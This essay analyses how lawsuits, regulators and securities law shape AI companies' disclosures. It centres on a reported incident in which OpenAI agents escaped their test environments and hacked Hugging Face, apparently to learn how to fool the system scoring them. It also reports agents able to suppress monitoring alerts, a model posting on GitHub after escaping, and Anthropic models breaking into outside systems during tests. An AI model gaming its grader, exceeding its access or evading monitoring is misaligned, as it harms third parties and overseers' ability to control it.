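Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the hack first. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended, when it still didn't know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an alert from an internal monitoring tool on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly claimed responsibility the following day.

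No US law seems to have required that announcement. A state official testified in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement.

OpenAI had a strong reason to admit the Hugging Face hack quickly, even without a legal duty to do so. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the break-in to law enforcement, so investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI. This fits Skinner's argument that companies disclose bad news early to avoid a charge of concealment. It also fits OpenAI's slower disclosure of the May incidents, which outsiders revealed in September. But OpenAI also discloses some incidents that others aren't about to discover. KQED reports that a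 day before admitting to the Hugging Face hack, the company had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to provide details of the hack. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face had less to fear from lawsuits because it was the victim, and it had been investigating for longer. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report. Alabama's subpoena about the hack came in August and California's in September, so criticism from the industry explains that promise better than legal pressure does.

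The original post by OpenAI (2026) also gave a slightly flattering account of how the company found out. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but didn't give a date. The August report gave the dates, which show that OpenAI's discovery came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. (The post did acknowledge that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when the two companies' teams first spoke.)

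OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which the two groups used to correct OpenAI's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had written in July that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how to fool the system that scored them.

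However, METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local. They also covered only a short period ending on 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. One would expect a company worried about lawsuits to set these limits. Researchers can learn a lot from the agents' behavior, but a plaintiff would be more interested in what managers knew and when. OpenAI may also have set the limits to get the report out quickly.

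The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Merken and Scarcella. Anthropic and Meta may have searched their records because of what happened at OpenAI, or found it easier to admit a problem that a rival had just admitted. Before Meta's disclosure, KQED had listed it among the developers that had reported no such incidents, and warned that this didn't mean none had occurred.

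### What did investigators demand?

In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that wanted more transparency from OpenAI, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and issued a subpoena that defined the hack partly by citing OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report. Public disclosures can therefore help investigators decide what to ask for. But the subpoena also covered any other case in July in which OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to a system, so a shorter post wouldn't have helped OpenAI much.

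California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena on 30 September. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

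If Bonta's account is right, the investigation didn't stop OpenAI from publishing, but OpenAI was much less willing to hand over internal records. A company can choose the wording of a public report and have its lawyers review it, but it has far less control over how a prosecutor will read an engineer's messages from the week of the attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is conducting its own investigation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

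The public has learned very little from the federal investigation, because the FTC normally keeps investigation material confidential. It also learned little in 2023, when the agency sent OpenAI a 20-page letter with questions about false statements by ChatGPT and the security of users' data. The public saw the questions because *The Washington Post* obtained the letter, but it didn't see OpenAI's answers.

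### Does California's suit punish candor?

Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers the community. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

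Bonta also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The two named defendants are OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, together they would owe only $400,000. But California courts can count misleading communications separately, which is how the state won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. A false safety claim that reaches millions of customers could therefore lead to much larger penalties than the accident that disproves it.

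The suit relies on OpenAI's assurances, admissions and omissions. If it relied only on the admissions, other developers would have a good reason to admit less.

| What Bonta uses | How he knows about it | What he uses it to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances about secure test environments and monitoring | OpenAI made them publicly | OpenAI misled the public |
| Warning signs before the hack | OpenAI described some in its August report | The hack was foreseeable |
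| Agents that could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI reported this in October | OpenAI's models are still dangerous |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI told his office | The hack wasn't an isolated case |
| Missing details about those incidents | OpenAI hasn't provided them | OpenAI is obstructing the investigation |

The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on its earlier assurances, which its later admissions contradict. A company that had been frank from the start would have less to fear. The suit gives developers a reason to make fewer comforting statements, which would be a small loss to the public, but the loss would be greater if they also made fewer specific promises. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. As with the penalties in SB 53, a company can avoid that accusation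 by writing a vaguer framework.

Candor is riskier under the nuisance claim because that claim doesn't require OpenAI to have said anything false. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's August report as showing that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of nearly the same thing. OpenAI had worded its report carefully, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. If it had left the signals out, Bonta might have had to wait for discovery to learn about them.

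OpenAI's disclosure of more than 80 incidents is the best example of candor hurting a company. OpenAI gave the figure to the attorney general's office, which put it in a lawsuit that news organizations covered nationwide. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it's better to tell regulators less. But Bonta also attacks OpenAI for withholding information about the incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public log lists only 28. If that's right, the company had published about a third of the incidents, and its silence about the rest became part of the case against it.

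Pusateri's complaint that the state singled out OpenAI is partly fair. Other developers have had similar incidents, and a developer that looked for them less carefully or disclosed less would be harder to target. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company on a large scale, and Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew about it. California would probably have investigated whoever was responsible, whether or not they admitted it.

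It's too early to know whether the suit will make OpenAI disclose less. The company kept publishing while the states were investigating, releasing its October report and a November study that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both against the company. If OpenAI's next account of a serious incident leaves out the warning signs, that would be decent evidence that the suit discouraged disclosure.

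### What have companies published after suits over deaths?

Families began suing chatbot companies over deaths in 2024. By November 2026, at least eight states had also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Florida accuses the company of concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

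The most informative response came after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI conceded in a post the same day that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

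OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company promised to add tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models.

The Raine suit probably contributed to this, but OpenAI was under other pressure too. In September 2025 the FTC ordered it and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Bonta discussed the Raine case with Altman that month and said he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The figures also accompanied an improvement, so OpenAI had good news to report. Outsiders can't check the figures without access to users' private conversations.

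OpenAI published the estimates even though a family could cite them in a lawsuit as proof that it knew how many vulnerable people used ChatGPT, so fear of lawsuits doesn't always prevent disclosure. OpenAI has been less informative about some later cases. In April 2026, when a woman sued over ChatGPT's alleged role in feeding her stalker's delusions, OpenAI's statement described better training and work with mental health clinicians. The part quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* includes no figures.

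Companies can also respond by changing the product. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, faced suits from several families and stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. That may have protected children better than publishing statistics would have, but outsiders learned little about how common the problem had been. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several of the families, so those cases won't have public trials.

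Injury suits can inform the public even when the company discloses nothing. A family often has access to the victim's account and can quote the conversations in its complaint, as the Raines did. Those conversations show in detail how a chatbot behaved in one terrible case, but only the company can show how often it behaves that way.

### What did Musk's suit against OpenAI reveal?

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its mission as a non-profit. By the time the case went to trial in 2026, it had revealed a lot about why OpenAI's leaders made certain decisions.

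In March 2024, OpenAI published some of the evidence itself, releasing old emails to show that Musk had known about its plans. Musk had replied "Yup" to a January 2016 email in which Sutskever wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

The email helps explain OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 because it shows that, seven years earlier, Sutskever already expected OpenAI to share less. He was responding to an argument that openness might help someone reckless build unsafe AI, so the email supports the safety explanation better than his 2023 interview did. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy for recruiting, which is some of the best evidence that a developer saw openness as a way to attract staff. OpenAI made the email public only because it wanted to win a lawsuit.

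Discovery produced material that OpenAI was unlikely to have volunteered. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the board accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Court filings released in January 2026 included diary entries by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017, he worried that telling Musk OpenAI was committed to remaining a non-profit would have been a lie if it changed its structure a few months later. Seeing these entries made public might well discourage executives at other companies from keeping diaries.

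These documents reveal much more about OpenAI's leaders than about its models. Musk's case concerned the company's structure and promises, so his lawyers had little reason to ask for test results or training data. Discovery is therefore an unreliable substitute for regular disclosure, because the public learns only about subjects that someone has a reason to sue over, and only if the documents become public before the parties settle.

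### Could the law protect companies that are candid?

Under US law, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs that a company made after an accident to prove that it was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But courts often don't extend this protection to a report that analyzes what went wrong. So OpenAI can generally improve its monitoring after an accident without giving plaintiffs evidence of negligence, but explaining why the old monitoring failed is riskier.

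Aviation has a stronger rule. Federal law prevents people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. They can still question witnesses and prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could keep a prompt and accurate incident report out of evidence without protecting the company from liability for the incident. It should probably not cover misleading reports, and it should leave the underlying records open to discovery so that a company can't hide damaging facts by putting them in a protected document.

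Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called for a law requiring AI companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. After the July hack, such records would have shown the instructions that OpenAI gave its agents, which Forlini noted were missing from OpenAI's August report. Companies would probably resist such a law because publishing the records could help plaintiffs and rivals. If the law let companies decide what to record, it would give them another reason to keep fewer records.

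## What does selling shares to the public force a company to reveal?

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document for its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Until then, outsiders had to piece together its finances from press reports and the company's occasional announcements. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

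### What does the law require?

An S-1 must cover the company's accounts, main risks, legal disputes and ownership, among other subjects. The company must also add any material fact that readers need to avoid being misled by the rest. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect, so even an unlikely event can be material if it would ruin the company.

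Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review the document but don't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors. Much of the pressure to make it accurate and complete comes from the fear of lawsuits. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement or a missing fact that the law required, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated carefully, so they have reason to question the company closely.

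The size of the penalty under this rule depends on the share price, not on how dangerous the false statement was. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If the company had misdescribed its safeguards and the price fell to $63 when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion in total, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But if the price fell from $97 to $85, buyers could claim nothing under this rule, because the shares would still be worth more than the offer price.

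### Why are the lists of risks so long?

A company that leaves out a risk may get sued if the risk comes true, while including it takes only another paragraph. A warning also protects the company, since investors who were told that the safeguards might fail can't easily argue later that the company hid the possibility. The SEC discourages generic warnings and requires a summary when the risk section runs past 15 pages, but it doesn't limit the section's length.

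However, companies can't present every risk as hypothetical. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a warning that someone could misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew this had happened. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have written with such cases in mind. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

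Risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Meta went public in 2012, and a newer filing by Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has 50,400 words on risks, so the length of Anthropic's risk section is only weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its products are.

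### What was new in Anthropic's S-1?

| Subject | What the S-1 added | What the public already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 | Occasional revenue figures |
| Computing | At least $475 billion promised to cloud providers, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips | Some of the individual deals |
| Control | A single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters | A trust can choose most of the board |
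| Models' behavior | Possible effects on the business, such as a catastrophe too large for insurers to cover | Break-ins during tests, and behavior resembling blackmail |
| Investigations and disputes | How a dispute with the Pentagon could cost it customers | The dispute itself, and a federal consumer-protection investigation |

The financial information was the most valuable because Anthropic had never published anything so complete. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in six months, about four times what it spent serving customers. This figure helps indicate how much computing power goes into training, but as a company-wide total it doesn't show how much went into any one model.

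The filing also shows who could make Anthropic disclose more or less. Shareholders of listed companies sometimes propose that management publish a report on a risk. At Anthropic, such a proposal can't win a majority unless the founders support it. The trust partly limits the founders' power, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

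The document contained much less news about the models. Mowshowitz describes a lot of it as Anthropic "playing the hits", now for investors. Mills highlights the disclosure that four models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic had already admitted to such break-ins in the summer, and had published its blackmail experiments in 2025.

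### What did the amendments add?

A company has to keep its S-1 up to date until it sells the shares, and Anthropic made its most important safety disclosure in these updates. The disclosure concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company reaches when AI doubles the pace at which its models improve.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it reported about the threshold |
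|---|---|---|
| 2 November | First amendment to the S-1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's study | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had probably not met it |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the S-1 | Anthropic had met it |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the warning on 2 November was new. The same amendment raised the company's total purchase commitments and leases to about $895 billion. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the last two entries in the table can both be true. The system card is about one model, while Anthropic based its 10 November decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Even so, someone who read only the system card would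 have missed the bigger news.

Securities law probably influenced when Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed a major threshold in its own safety policy. If it had sold $81 billion of shares without mentioning this, buyers might have sued when they found out. In the public version of its August risk report, where it faced less legal risk, it had described the speed-up in its research only as less than a factor of two. But the research may have accelerated since August, and METR was about to publish its own estimate, so Anthropic might have updated its position anyway. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company at least 20 business days after finishing its review, which here means mid-December or later. Those letters could show whether officials asked for any of the safety language.

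### Does a prospectus tell the public what it needs to know?

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean, objects that the company assesses the risks AI poses to its shareholders but not to everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI, and nothing about workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" explaining, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

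Some of his examples are unfair to Anthropic. For instance, he mentions a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud, which wasn't Anthropic's product. But he is right about the gap, which exists because the legal test for including a harm in a prospectus is whether it could seriously hurt the business. A catastrophe qualifies because it could destroy the company, but modest harm to millions of people who will never sue may not.

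Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays down the catastrophe. The S-1 deals with the danger to humanity briefly and in the passive voice, writing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Readers wouldn't guess from this that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, a figure Nolan reports. Mills calls the same document "unusually candid". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the S-1 is extraordinarily candid for a company filing but rather mild beside what Anthropic's own leaders have said.

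A warning also doesn't oblige the company to do anything about the danger. Anthropic can tell investors that its safeguards may fail without promising to improve them. According to Anthropic's website, the policy that contains the threshold is still voluntary.

The best reason to trust the filing is that the company could pay billions of dollars for getting it wrong. This reason is strong for specific facts, such as revenue or the number of models involved in break-ins, but weaker for warnings. Investors lose money when a company turns out to be in worse shape than it claimed, so they sue over false reassurance and hardly ever over excessive pessimism. A company therefore risks little by warning about a catastrophe it considers unlikely.

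By the same reasoning, the reassuring parts of a prospectus deserve more attention than the frightening ones. According to Mills, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models behind the break-ins pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Making that claim falsely would be riskier in an S-1 than in a blog post. Still, the company could truthfully say it "found no evidence" even if it hadn't looked very hard.

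### What have SpaceX and OpenAI disclosed?

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Its list of risks took up 38 of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so AI is only part of what it has to describe, and the shorter list doesn't show that it was less candid about AI.

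A developer that is part of a larger company can also have less to tell investors. A setback that would be material to xAI on its own might not be material to SpaceX as a whole. Other companies' filings can provide a little of the missing information. Anthropic's filing, for example, lists SpaceX among its large customers and discloses a commitment to buy computing power from it.

The public hasn't seen a filing from OpenAI because the company submitted its draft to the SEC confidentially in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Meanwhile, the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)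 reports. Private investors can ask for a lot of information, but they usually have to keep it confidential.

According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a company must publish its S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. OpenAI submitted its first draft a month before its agents hacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI goes ahead with the offering, readers will be able to compare how it described its safeguards before and after the hack, which would be better evidence of candor than either version alone.

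Preparing to sell shares can also make a company say less elsewhere, because the law restricts publicity that might stir up demand before investors have a prospectus. When Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft on 1 June, it gave no price, number of shares or financial information. Amodei still published a long essay on the dangers of AI in September, so the restriction seems to affect talk about the business more than about safety.

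### What does a listed company have to keep disclosing?

After the sale, a listed company publishes an annual report and shorter reports during the year, and updates its list of risks when they change materially. It must also meet the four-day deadline for announcing a material cybersecurity incident. The four days start when the company judges the incident material, but it can't unreasonably delay that judgment.

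This rule is of limited use for AI incidents because it covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's model broke into someone else's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the developer might not have to file a notice. It would have a stronger duty to file if a thief copied its model weights and the theft was material.

Shareholders also have less power to sue a company for withholding information after it first sells its shares than during that sale. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, even when a regulation required the company to disclose the information. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information.

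Employees gain some protection when their company is listed, because federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had misled investors about a safety test could now rely on that law as well as SB 53.

### Are listed companies more open about AI?

Meta and IBM have both followed these rules for years, yet Meta scored 31 and IBM scored 95 on the transparency index in 2025, so securities law can't explain the difference. Being listed doesn't seem to raise scores in general. Google, Amazon and Meta averaged 37 that year, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which weren't listed, averaged about 41.

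The comparison is a slightly unfair test of securities law, because the index mostly covers information that investors don't need. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so the sources of a model's training data are unlikely to be material unless they lead to a very expensive lawsuit. The model that IBM documented so thoroughly cost a trivial amount for a company of its size. IBM could legally have told its shareholders almost nothing about that model, so something other than securities law must explain its openness.

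The rules should affect Anthropic more than Meta or IBM because Anthropic's business depends almost entirely on its models. A serious safety failure, or a decision to delay a major release, could easily be material to its investors. But the rules won't require it to publish how it trained a model or how each safety test turned out, unless investors have a financial reason to care.
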